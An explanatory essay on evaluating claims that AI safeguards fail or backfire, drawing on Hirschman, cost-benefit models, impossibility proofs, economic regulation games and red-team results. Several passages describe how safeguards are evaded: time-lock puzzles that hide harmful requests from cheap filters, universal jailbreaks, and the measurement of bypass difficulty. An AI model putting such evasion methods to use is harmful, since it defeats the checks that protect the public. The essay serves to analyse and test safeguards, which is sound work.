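# How to evaluate claims that AI safeguards fail or backfire

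## What a claim of failure or backfire says

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or enabling harm. The companies that build the most capable AI models use several safeguards, because a model that can help a nurse or a network engineer can also help somebody who wants to poison people or break into a hospital's computers. A few governments now require developers to explain how they manage these risks. Critics often claim that a given safeguard does not work or makes things worse, and sometimes they are right. To judge such a claim, a reader has to work out exactly what the critic is asserting and which facts would make it true or false.

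Safeguards come in four main kinds. Refusal training trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. For example, if a user asks a chatbot for a text message that will pass for one from her neighbour's bank, the chatbot declines. A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful, much as a spam filter does with email. If a teenager types a question about making explosives into a homework app, a classifier can end the exchange before the main model responds. Monitoring is the review of use, during or after the event, to detect misuse and act on it. For example, staff at an AI company might notice that an account has been producing fake invoices all week and close it. An access control is a rule on who may use a model or a capability, such as a requirement to pass a passport check before opening an account.

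Developers usually combine these. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses all four. The parts depend on one another. For example, banning an account achieves little if the user can open another in a minute, so the developer pairs bans with identity checks. Critics can still cite the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that no technical safeguard reliably prevents harmful behaviour in every context, and that evidence on how well safeguards perform across real uses is limited.

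### Three claims inside one complaint

"This safeguard is a mistake" can mean at least three things. An ineffectiveness claim is that the safeguard leaves the amount of harm about the same. A backfire claim is that total harm is greater with the safeguard than without it. A tradeoff claim is that the safeguard reduces harm, but not by enough to justify its drawbacks.

Critics might make three different claims about an identity check on a model that is good at finding security holes in software. They might say that criminals will use stolen documents, so the number of break-ins will stay the same (ineffectiveness). They might say that the check will keep out the overworked technician at a small hospital while criminals use something else, so break-ins will go up (backfire). Or they might say that it will stop some criminals but delay thousands of honest researchers by weeks (cost). Each claim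 needs its own evidence, and disproving one does not disprove the others.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave these arguments their best-known names. *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) traces three standard objections to reform through the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. Futility, which matches the ineffectiveness claim, is the objection that a reform will not noticeably reduce the problem. Perversity, which matches the backfire claim, is the objection that it will make the problem worse. Jeopardy is the objection that it will endanger an earlier, valued achievement. Jeopardy is narrower than the cost claim, and *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture Hirschman gave while writing the book, treats it as a special form of the argument that a change has unacceptable costs. An AI example of jeopardy would be the worry that strict access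 controls will destroy a tradition of open research.

Hirschman also remarks that it is hard to argue futility and perversity at the same time, so a useful first check is whether a critic argues both. If a critic says that a classifier stops nobody and also that it drives attackers to more dangerous tools, the two claims seem to conflict, because attackers whom the classifier does not stop have no reason to switch. A useless safeguard can still do harm, for example by making people careless, but the critic has to explain how.

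### Why recognising the pattern does not refute the argument

Showing that a claim fits the perversity argument on Hirschman's list does not refute it, but he did give some grounds for suspecting such claims. He thought perverse effects were much rarer than the people who invoke them suppose, and that side effects more often reduce a benefit than reverse it. Seat belts may make some drivers less careful and so cause some accidents, he wrote, but they are unlikely to raise the total number of fatal ones. He had also checked one case himself, a Colombian land reform law of 1936. Most local accounts held that it had led landowners to evict the tenants it was meant to turn into owners. Hirschman went through the historical record and concluded that critics had defamed the law and that it had several useful accomplishments.

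None of this makes a particular backfire claim false, and Hirschman conceded that perverse effects "do show up here and there". In a later American Prospect article about the book, he advised reformers to take all three arguments seriously because opponents are good at spotting real dangers. He described a memorandum that listed every way a plan to collect child support from absent fathers' wages might go wrong, from off-the-books jobs to false identities. He thought such a list was worth having, but being able to imagine a perverse reaction is very little evidence of how often it will happen.

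Labelling a claim this way doesn't show that it is false, as a later dispute illustrates. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, Sunstein (2022) applied Hirschman's categories to critics of "nudges", light interventions such as reminders and default settings that steer people without forcing them. These critics included the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had argued that nudges achieve little and draw support away from stronger policies. In *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) replied that saying a measure fails or backfires "is not reactionary when it is true", and that their doubts came from pooled analyses of trials.

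The two sides hardly differ on the main point. Sunstein himself reports that some nudges have very large effects, some have modest effects, some have no measurable effect, and a few have the opposite of the intended effect. He wants each claim tested. One of his examples is a testable backfire claim. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argue that automatic enrolment in American workplace pensions can lower total saving, because it starts people at a contribution of 3 percent, less than some would have chosen for themselves. This claim specifies a mechanism and a quantity, and payroll records can show whether it is true.

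One of Hirschman's reasons for expecting perverse effects to be uncommon may apply poorly to AI. He reasoned that policy-making is repetitive, so officials notice past failures and correct them. This requires someone to see the results, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, which leaves outsiders with less to learn from.

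### Comparing two worlds

All three claims compare a world with the safeguard to a world without it. They also presuppose a threat model, a description of who might misuse the system, for what purpose, and with what skill and resources. A safeguard that is worthless against a foreign intelligence service can still be very useful against an angry amateur. In Clymer and colleagues' threat model, a "novice" has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and only someone who spends more than two weeks on the project counts as making an attempt.

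The same kind of comparison appears in the debate over open-weight models, whose safeguards can be removed because anyone can download, run and modify the models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed that analysts assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps: stating the threat model, describing the existing risk and defences, giving evidence of the added risk, assessing how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and setting out the assumptions and uncertainties. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the tools people already have.

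Whether a safeguard seems to help or backfire depends on which situations are compared. Clymer and colleagues distinguish three: no AI assistant, an unprotected assistant and a protected one. Suppose, with invented figures, that expected harm is $10 million a year with no assistant, $50 million with an unprotected assistant and $14 million with a protected one. A critic could correctly say that the protected assistant adds $4 million of harm compared with no assistant, which is relevant to whether to release the model. Whether the safeguard works is a matter of comparing the protected assistant with the unprotected one, and here the safeguard averts $36 million of harm. But if the developer would not have released the model without the safeguard, the alternative to the protected assistant is no assistant. The safeguard has then made possible a release that adds $4 million of harm, which has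 to be weighed against the model's benefits.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is universal if it works across a whole class of harmful requests and narrow if it works on only a few. Finding one shows that the safeguard is imperfect, but does not by itself establish harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that testers can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

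Clymer and colleagues offer one way to make the connection, through time. In their model

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage per success, p(t) the chance of success for somebody who invests time t, and f(t) the distribution of how much time people are willing to invest. A safeguard leaves a, D and f(t) alone and delays success. Say an attacker needs 50 answers and gets five a week from an unprotected model, so that the work takes ten weeks. If finding ways round the safeguard costs eight weeks more, the same chance of success now takes eighteen. Everybody who would have given up between the tenth week and the eighteenth falls short of it, although every one of them could in principle have got through.

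The argument is weaker when safeguards are easy to evade. A universal jailbreak that anyone can copy from a website might cut the eight-week delay to minutes. Delay also helps little when an attacker needs only a few answers, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. They describe theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

### An account of benefits and costs

A simpler calculation takes in the costs as well:

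**net benefit = M × s × (1 − d) × h − L × f × v − R**

- M is the number of misuse attempts in some period, say a year.
- s is the share of those attempts that the safeguard stops.
- d is the share of stopped attempts in which the person gets the same result elsewhere. Such a move to another tool is called displacement.
- h is the harm per successful attempt.
- L is the number of legitimate uses.
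- f is the share of legitimate uses that the safeguard wrongly blocks. These are false alarms.
- v is the value lost per wrongful block.
- R is the harm from changed behaviour, for instance risk compensation, the greater risk-taking of people who feel protected.

Many attempts would fail with or without AI, so M should count only those that would succeed if nothing stopped them. The term d depends on what researchers call capability gain or uplift, which is what a model lets a user do beyond what other available tools allow. If the gain is zero, everyone the safeguard stops can get the same result elsewhere, and d approaches 1 for anyone who keeps trying.

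As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 misuse attempts a year and the safeguard stops 60 percent of them. Half of the people it stops get what they wanted elsewhere, and each successful misuse does $100,000 of harm. The safeguard then averts 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $30 million, of harm a year. Suppose there are also 10 million legitimate uses a year, and the safeguard wrongly blocks one in a thousand of them at a loss of $50 each. Those errors cost $0.5 million. If R is zero, the safeguard is worth $29.5 million a year.

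If only d changes, from 0.5 to 0.99, the harm averted falls to $0.6 million and the net benefit to $0.1 million. The net benefit reaches zero at a d of about 0.992. The share of attempts stopped matters little by comparison. With d at 0.5, the safeguard would cover its costs even if it stopped only 1 percent of attempts. Evidence that 99 in 100 attackers get through would therefore be alarming, but it would not show that the safeguard does more harm than good.

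False alarms would cancel the $30 million only if they reached 6 percent of legitimate uses, sixty times the assumed rate. If d were 0.99, 0.12 percent would be enough. A backfire claim would hold in the original example only if R exceeded $30 million, the equivalent of 300 additional successful attacks. If d were 0.99, seven additional successful attacks would be enough.

| What the critic says | Term at issue | Evidence that can estimate it |
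|---|---|---|
| Attackers get past it | s is near 0 | Adversarial tests that record skill and time spent; records of real misuse |
| They will get it elsewhere | d is near 1 | Tests of the model against other tools; records of where blocked users went |
| There is little harm to prevent | M or h is small | Records of real misuse; controlled experiments on capability gain; expert judgement |
| It gets in the way of honest work | L × f × v is large | Measured false alarms on ordinary traffic; studies of what blocked users lost |
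| It makes people behave worse | R is large | Controlled experiments; before-and-after records; experience in other fields |

Only the last row can support a backfire claim in the strict sense, although wrongful blocks may contribute to it. When a safeguard blocks the hospital technician, her lost afternoon counts under v, and any break-in that follows because she left a security hole unrepaired counts under R. Counting the break-in under both would overstate the case against the safeguard. Theoretical arguments can help identify which terms should be large, but they rarely provide a figure.

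The terms are not independent. Tightening a classifier usually raises both s and f. A more serious problem is that the attackers who evade a safeguard may be the ones who do most of the damage. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 attempts come from amateurs who would do $10,000 of harm each, and ten come from experts who would do about $9 million each. The average is still $100,000. But if all 600 stopped attempts come from amateurs, and half of those amateurs go elsewhere, the safeguard averts $3 million of harm instead of $30 million. Doing the calculation separately for each threat model avoids this error.

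Displacement also depends on what other suppliers do. If a dozen companies offer the same capability, each can say that its own safeguard is pointless because users can switch to the other eleven, and each may be right as long as the others have no safeguards. Bengio and colleagues raise a related problem with marginal risk, which is that a series of releases can increase risk substantially even if each one adds an acceptable amount.

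Putting a dollar figure on h and v also invites argument, because it means weighing a possible death against a researcher's wasted morning. Hirschman thought that arguments from cost persuade fewer people than flat claims of futility or perversity for this reason. R usually has the least data behind it, and analysts tend to set it to zero when they have no measurement. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* says that incomplete risk studies are insufficient evidence of added risk, but that this does not make their analysis wrong. Similarly, a backfire claim with no estimate of R is insufficient evidence of backfire, though its analysis may still be right. Who should produce the estimate is a question of burden of proof.

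## Mathematical and economic arguments that safeguards must fail or do harm

Some critics use mathematical proofs to argue that no safeguard can stop every attack. Others use economic and philosophical models to argue that certain safety measures make things worse, because companies respond by investing less in safety or by building more dangerous systems. These arguments help readers see what would have to be true for a safeguard to fail or backfire. Readers still need evidence to judge whether it is true of a particular safeguard and how much harm follows.

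### Vassilev's proof

In May 2026, the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, the US government's standards institute. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) argues that for any finite set of safeguards, some prompt will get past them.

The argument adapts logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no finite, consistent set of rules can prove every true statement of arithmetic. Adding a rule to cover a missing statement produces a larger set of rules with gaps of its own. *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable* (2020) had already drawn a parallel with AI: developers can retrain a system on an input that fooled it, but the retrained system will have blind spots too.

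In a preprint posted in December 2025, Vassilev assumes a chatbot that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its owner has a policy of blocking certain prompts, and there are infinitely many of them because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text. A "checker", which stands for all the safeguards together, accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of that statement. Vassilev also assumes that everything an AI system does is computation, so that the theorem covers every kind of AI.

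The proof uses a version of Gödel's theorem, published by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin in 1974, about the shortest program that prints a given piece of text. Suppose a checker could verify that no program within a limit of, say, a million bits prints some blocked prompt. A program could then search all blocked prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and print that prompt. Writing down the number one million takes only about 20 bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. So if the limit is large enough, this program is shorter than the limit but prints a prompt that no program within the limit can print, which is impossible. The checker therefore cannot verify some true statements of this kind.

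These statements are about the length of programs. Vassilev concludes from them that some prompts will evade any policy, but this conclusion requires a further step, because a filter can block a prompt without using any information about the shortest program that prints it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt lets nothing through, even though the theorem applies to it. The claim that attackers can beat any set of safeguards must therefore mean any set that still lets people use the system.

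Other proofs establish this narrower claim more directly. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can produce any finite string of text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide which outputs the policy forbids. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for "programs that would do something harmful when run", because no algorithm can work out in every case what a program will do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly shows that no automatic filter between an AI agent and a computer can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. Both results rule out a filter that makes no errors, but a filter can still block everything dangerous if its owner accepts that it will also block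 some harmless things.

Vassilev's theorem leaves out most of what a developer would want to know. It doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that beats the safeguards, as he notes. It doesn't distinguish a prompt that extracts one vague sentence about a nerve agent from one that extracts complete instructions. It also doesn't measure the effect of updates. Vassilev writes that adding new rules makes attacks harder, because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. If the theorem is right, some other prompt will still work, but it may take much longer to find.

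Real chatbots also limit the length of a prompt. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case and points out that no organisation could test every prompt that fits. But Amer and colleagues observe that if outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite list, so a perfect filter exists in principle, although no general method produces it. The same reasoning applies to prompts. A proof about infinite sets of text therefore can't settle whether safeguards on real systems must fail, and the main question becomes how many resources a good filter takes to build.

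### Filters that are cheaper than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) assume that a prompt filter runs much faster than the model it protects. This is realistic, since a company running a second model of the same size on every message would pay about twice as much. They also argue that if a filter were as capable as the model, its owner might as well use the filter instead.

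Their main result relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a fixed and fairly large amount of computation. If a puzzle hides a harmful request, a model with enough time can solve it and read the request, while a faster, weaker filter can't tell the puzzle from an innocent message. Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, this defeats every prompt filter that runs much faster than the model, if time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.

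They prove a related result for filters on answers. For any model there is another, with a similar running time, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter can run for longer than the model, because judging harm can itself be hard. One of their examples is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of clients.

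Both results establish that such models exist. Ball and colleagues construct the model for their proof, and concede that its behavior may be contrived. They defend this by noting that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial have later turned out to be real. In 2016, for instance, an attacker used such a flaw in contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain, to steal more than $60 million. This is a good reason to test whether deployed models have the weakness, but it doesn't show that they do, or how many criminals could use it.

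The paper is also less negative about safeguards than its title suggests. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't secure it on their own, so developers need to work on the model's internals as well. This supports combining classifiers with measures such as refusal training.

### From "a bypass exists" to "the safeguard does nothing"

None of these proofs shows that a safeguard leaves the amount of harm about the same. In the account of benefits and costs, a safeguard is ineffective only if s, the share of misuse attempts it stops, is close to zero, or d, the share of stopped attempts that succeed elsewhere, is close to 1. The existence of a bypass doesn't show that either is true. If nobody finds the bypass, the safeguard could still stop every attempt.

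Amer and colleagues prove that when no algorithm can decide which outputs a policy forbids, every filter makes infinitely many errors, but they also show that these errors can be as rare as anyone likes. For example, a filter could use a list of the model's most common outputs, long enough to cover 99.9 percent of ordinary use, and pass only the permitted outputs on that list. It would never let a forbidden output through, and in ordinary use it would wrongly block less than one output in a thousand. It would still be wrong about infinitely many strings of text, nearly all of which no one will ever see. This filter is a mathematical device, since somebody would have to judge every item on the list correctly, but it shows that proving a filter makes infinitely many errors doesn't establish how often they occur.

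Critics can rightly object that averages over ordinary use don't capture the risk from attackers, who choose their prompts on purpose. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss that results. If one use in a million comes from an attacker, who succeeds 10 percent of the time and then does at least $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least 10 cents per use. If a better filter cuts the success rate to 1 percent, that minimum falls to one cent. The impossibility theorem applies equally to both filters and doesn't provide any of the three quantities, so someone has to measure them.

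Computer security has had a similar impossibility result for decades. Fred Cohen, a computer scientist cited by Amer and colleagues, showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a virus. Virus scanners are still useful, and people evaluate them by how many viruses they catch and how often they flag harmless files.

Vassilev doesn't draw the pessimistic conclusion. In a June 2026 NIST release, he describes the goal as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends having "red teams" (testers who act as attackers) constantly search for new bypasses, updating the safeguards frequently, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

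Making a safeguard more expensive to bypass can reduce the number of people who get past it, even if a bypass always exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse a model. 900 of them would spend up to $1,000, 90 up to $10,000, and ten up to $1 million. If a working bypass costs $100 to find, all 1,000 would pay for it. At $5,000 only 100 would, and at $50,000 only ten would.

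The cost of a bypass may stay low, however. Vassilev notes that finding unknown flaws in conventional software has often taken the resources of a nation state, whereas AI systems accept human language, which gives attackers endless ways to disguise what they want. He also warns that when hackers find a flaw in one company's system, someone usually exploits the same flaw elsewhere soon afterwards. If the first person to find a $50,000 bypass posts it online, the other 999 people in the example can use it for free until the developer fixes it. The claim that safeguards are ineffective could then be correct, but the evidence for it would be the price of a bypass and the speed of repairs, which testers can measure.

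### When a weak rule lowers safety

Economic models can support the stronger claim that a safety measure backfires. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game between two companies. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model and decides how much to invest in its performance and safety. A specialist then adapts the model for one field, such as health care, and can invest further in either. The two companies share the revenue, and customers pay more for a product that performs better or is safer.

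Before the game starts, a regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The minimum is θG for the general developer and θD for the specialist's finished product. Neither company may go below its minimum, but either can decline to take part, in which case both earn nothing.

In the simplest version of the game, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, the companies split revenue equally, and an investment of x costs x². Performance works the same way but independently of safety, so it can be ignored for now. Without regulation, each company invests 0.25 in safety, and the product has a safety level of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

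The developer would like to spend less and let the specialist make up the difference. Without regulation this doesn't work, because the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does. If the developer invested nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and the developer's share of the revenue would fall to 0.125.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 it already reaches, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer now knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4, however unsafe the original model is. The developer can therefore invest nothing and still collect half of 0.4, a profit of 0.2, which is better than 0.1875. The specialist has to do all the work, and it stops at the legal minimum because any further safety would cost it more than it would earn. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the specialist's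 profit from safety falls to 0.04.

Applying the formulas in Laufer and colleagues to several rules gives these results:

| Rule | Developer invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| θD = 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| θD = 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
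| θD = 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| θG = 0.3 and θD = 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A minimum of 0.3 changes nothing, because half of 0.3 is less than the developer already earns. A minimum of 0.6 that applies only to the specialist raises safety, even though the developer still invests nothing. The specialist loses money on safety but stays in the market because it earns 0.1875 from performance.

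In the last row, where the rule binds both companies, safety rises to 0.6 and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each company benefits when the other invests in safety, so both would like to agree to invest more, but the specialist moves last and would break the agreement. A legal minimum for both makes the agreement enforceable. Laufer and colleagues prove that a slightly stricter rule on both companies raises safety and both companies' earnings in a broad class of games, though it may not do so when investing in safety already makes performance much cheaper. Very high minimums can drive companies out of the market.

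Backfire is also widespread in the model. Laufer and colleagues prove that, when costs are quadratic, some rule backfires in every game where both companies would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. In simulations, backfire persists when the companies bargain over how to split the revenue. But they prove only that a harmful rule exists, and they leave the general size of the effect to future work. In the simplest version, only minimums between 0.375 and 0.5 that apply to the specialist alone lower safety. The largest possible drop is 25 percent, and a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety by only 2 percent.

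The model also makes assumptions that a critic would have to defend. Most of the analysis has one developer and one specialist, so a developer that cuts back on safety can't lose business to a competitor. Safety in the model is a single number that either company can raise, whereas some real safeguards work only if the developer builds them in. The market must also reward safety already, because if the companies would invest nothing in it without a rule, a rule can't make them invest less. A critic could apply the model to a law that requires medical software firms to add safeguards but doesn't regulate the developer of the AI they build on. The critic would need to show that the legal minimum is below what those firms already achieve, and that the developer cut its own safety work in response.

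### Safety gains that companies spend on performance

Companies can also respond to better safety technology by taking more risk, which is risk compensation by developers rather than by users. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets readers explore a model in which companies competing to build AI choose between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how it works.

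Suppose a company's most capable system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and researchers discover a technique that halves the risk. If the company adopts it and changes nothing else, the risk falls to 5 percent. But rivals can use the technique too, so the company may build a more capable and riskier system to stay ahead. If the risk then rises to 8 percent, the company has traded part of the safety improvement for performance, and at 10 percent it has traded all of it. The technique has backfired only if the risk goes above 10 percent.

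In the model, competition can erode the whole benefit of a safety improvement. Risk can also rise above its original level, but according to Modeling Cooperation this requires two restrictive assumptions, that the improvement applies at every level of performance and that a particular formula decides who wins the race. The group considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice. So the model supports claims that safeguards are ineffective much better than claims that they backfire.

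It also shows when safety improvements do reduce risk. Some companies may already be near the point where further performance gains are prohibitively expensive. They can't convert extra safety into more performance, so their risk falls. Careless companies are more likely to be near that point, because they have already pushed performance as far as it will go. A small safety improvement may therefore do more good at a reckless company than at a fairly cautious one, which has room to take on more risk. Large improvements can help both.

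How far this applies to real companies depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a related model to study how the price of computing power affects spending on safety. It calculates the companies' best strategies for chosen parameter values, so its results are no more reliable than those values.

Some experimental work tests the behaviour these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants competed in a simplified race where unsafe development was faster but risked a personal loss. The experimenters varied that loss while keeping the rules of competition the same, and found that falling behind pushed people towards unsafe choices. This supports the idea that competition encourages risk-taking, but it doesn't show how much of a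 safety improvement an AI company, with lawyers, investors and a reputation, would give up.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further with a philosophical argument that some safety work is dangerous because it succeeds. They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die rather than break a few bones.

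They apply this to AI with three premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of its first failure.

If all three are true, and people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, then they shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the premises look reasonable but most people will find the conclusion hard to accept. They then consider three ways to avoid it.

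**Optimists** reject the first premise, arguing that the failure may never happen if safety improves faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people, and that perfection gets harder to approach the closer it is, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. They add that even if AI itself helps with safety, its power to protect and to harm will fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough to cause the failure.

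**Mitigation** is an objection to the second premise. The idea is to limit the damage from a failure, as a net does for a climber. They reply that damage control depends on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it. They accept ordinary measures, such as an antiviral drug for a virus that an AI system is about to release. They also accept that it could be a good idea to fix handles to the rock, which would make a fall less likely and let the climber catch herself.

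**Holism** is the view that safety measures make the first failure worse but should be judged by the total outcome. People might learn from a serious failure, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. In another version, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is clearly right, even though the first successful attack will then be a larger one, on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village but reply that nobody can be as certain about AI, and that AI that seems safe may attract more funding and so bring a catastrophe forward.

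The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Something like the first premise also holds for hospitals and airlines, where accidents will keep happening, but Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilised instruments and maintenance checklists from their argument. They say that sterilising an instrument doesn't obviously make it more dangerous over time. Applying the argument to AI therefore means asking whether each safeguard makes AI more dangerous over time. A classifier that blocks questions about explosives would fall under the argument only if it led to more powerful AI before the first major failure, for example if a company released a model that it would have held back without the classifier.

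The argument also depends on how likely failure is with the safeguard in place. Suppose that without a safeguard, an AI system fails after two years and kills 20,000 people. With the safeguard, it fails after four years, when it is more powerful, and kills 80,000. If both failures are certain, the safeguard leads to 60,000 more deaths. But if the safeguard, or whatever people do with the extra two years, lowers the chance of the later failure below 25 percent, the expected number of deaths falls below 20,000 and the safeguard is worth having.

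The argument also assumes that the first failure accounts for all the harm. A climber who falls stops climbing, but companies might keep building AI after a disaster. If the failure in year two didn't stop them, and a second one killed 80,000 people in year four, the world without the safeguard would lose 100,000 people, compared with 80,000 in the world with it. The argument works best if an early disaster would stop or redirect AI development and a later one would come too late to do so. That may be true, but it is a prediction about politics and industry. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their answers to the three replies may rest on empirical assumptions that need further study.

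### Testing a theoretical argument against a real safeguard

A reader can start by separating the premises that simplify the mathematics from those that describe the world. "The model can produce any finite string" is a simplification, and the theorem that Amer and colleagues prove depends on it, so the theorem doesn't apply to a chatbot whose answers have a maximum length. A critic who cites such a proof has to explain why its conclusion should apply to the real system. "Developers will cut their own safety work if their customers have to make up the difference" is a claim about companies. Budgets, staffing and test results from before and after a new rule could disprove it.

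The range of values over which the result holds matters just as much. In the simplest version of the regulation game, a minimum of 0.3 on the specialist has no effect, 0.4 lowers safety and 0.6 raises it. The game therefore doesn't support an argument against a strict rule, since it predicts that such a rule would raise safety. Critics should say where the real case falls in the range and whether a small change in their assumptions would reverse the conclusion.

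Whether an argument amounts to a backfire claim depends on the size of the effect, which impossibility proofs do not provide. For the other arguments, the relevant figure is R, the harm from changed behaviour, measured in the same units as the harm the safeguard averts.

| Argument | Fact to establish in a real case | Where the result holds | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some prompt or output always gets past (Vassilev; Amer and colleagues) | Attackers can afford to find a bypass before defenders close it | Policies that no algorithm can decide, on systems that stay useful and have no length limit | None given |
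| Cheap filters can't keep up (Ball and colleagues) | A deployed model has the weakness, and attackers can use it | Models that the authors construct for the proof | None given |
| Weak rules backfire (Laufer and colleagues) | The developer cuts back because the specialist must make up the difference | Minimums at or below the level the market already reaches | At most a quarter of safety in the simplest version |
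| Companies spend safety on performance (Trager and colleagues) | Companies have room to gain performance by taking more risk | Companies operating below the performance boundary | Part or all of the gain; more only under restrictive assumptions |
| Safety leads to a worse disaster (Cappelen and colleagues) | The safeguard makes AI more powerful at its first major failure | Failure stays likely, and an early failure would prevent later ones | None given |

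## Adversarial tests of refusals and classifiers

Testers have to attack a safeguard to find out how hard it is to bypass, because no theorem gives the answer. In a red-team test, people or programs try to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system, and they record how often they succeed, how long they need and what they get. The results are mainly evidence about s, the share of misuse attempts that a safeguard stops. Critics and developers both misread them. A safeguard can have failed completely even if only one attempt in 50,000 succeeded, and a jailbreak that counts as a success can produce a wrong answer.

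### What a red-team test measures

The most quoted figure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. This rate depends heavily on what the testers count as an attempt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers sent 695,000 queries to a system modelled on the classifiers that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, and found 13 serious jailbreaks, or about one per 53,000 queries. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight of the test's questions about weapons of mass destruction, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An attacker who has one of those four can reuse it, so the rate per query doesn't measure how often later attacks would succeed.

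The time a skilled person needs to find a bypass is a better guide to difficulty, and some testers convert it into dollars. The range of questions a bypass works on also matters, because an attacker with a project may need dozens of answers, and only a universal jailbreak is likely to supply them. The answers must also be useful, which testers usually judge by comparing them with the same model's answers without safeguards.

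### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In a fixed-attack test, testers prepare a list of jailbreaks and run the same list against every system. These tests take little effort, are repeatable, and allow fair comparisons between companies. But real attackers change their approach when something fails, and a developer can train a system to withstand a known list. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches how a particular defence responds and revises the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) documents many published claims of robustness that adaptive testing has overturned.

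Failing a fixed test is therefore more informative than passing one. The research organisation FAR.AI based its "Minimal Standard" for safeguards on this idea. Under the standard, a system should at least withstand attacks that anybody can look up. To apply it, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500.

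In June and July 2026 they ran these against the flagship models of four companies, with harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72.

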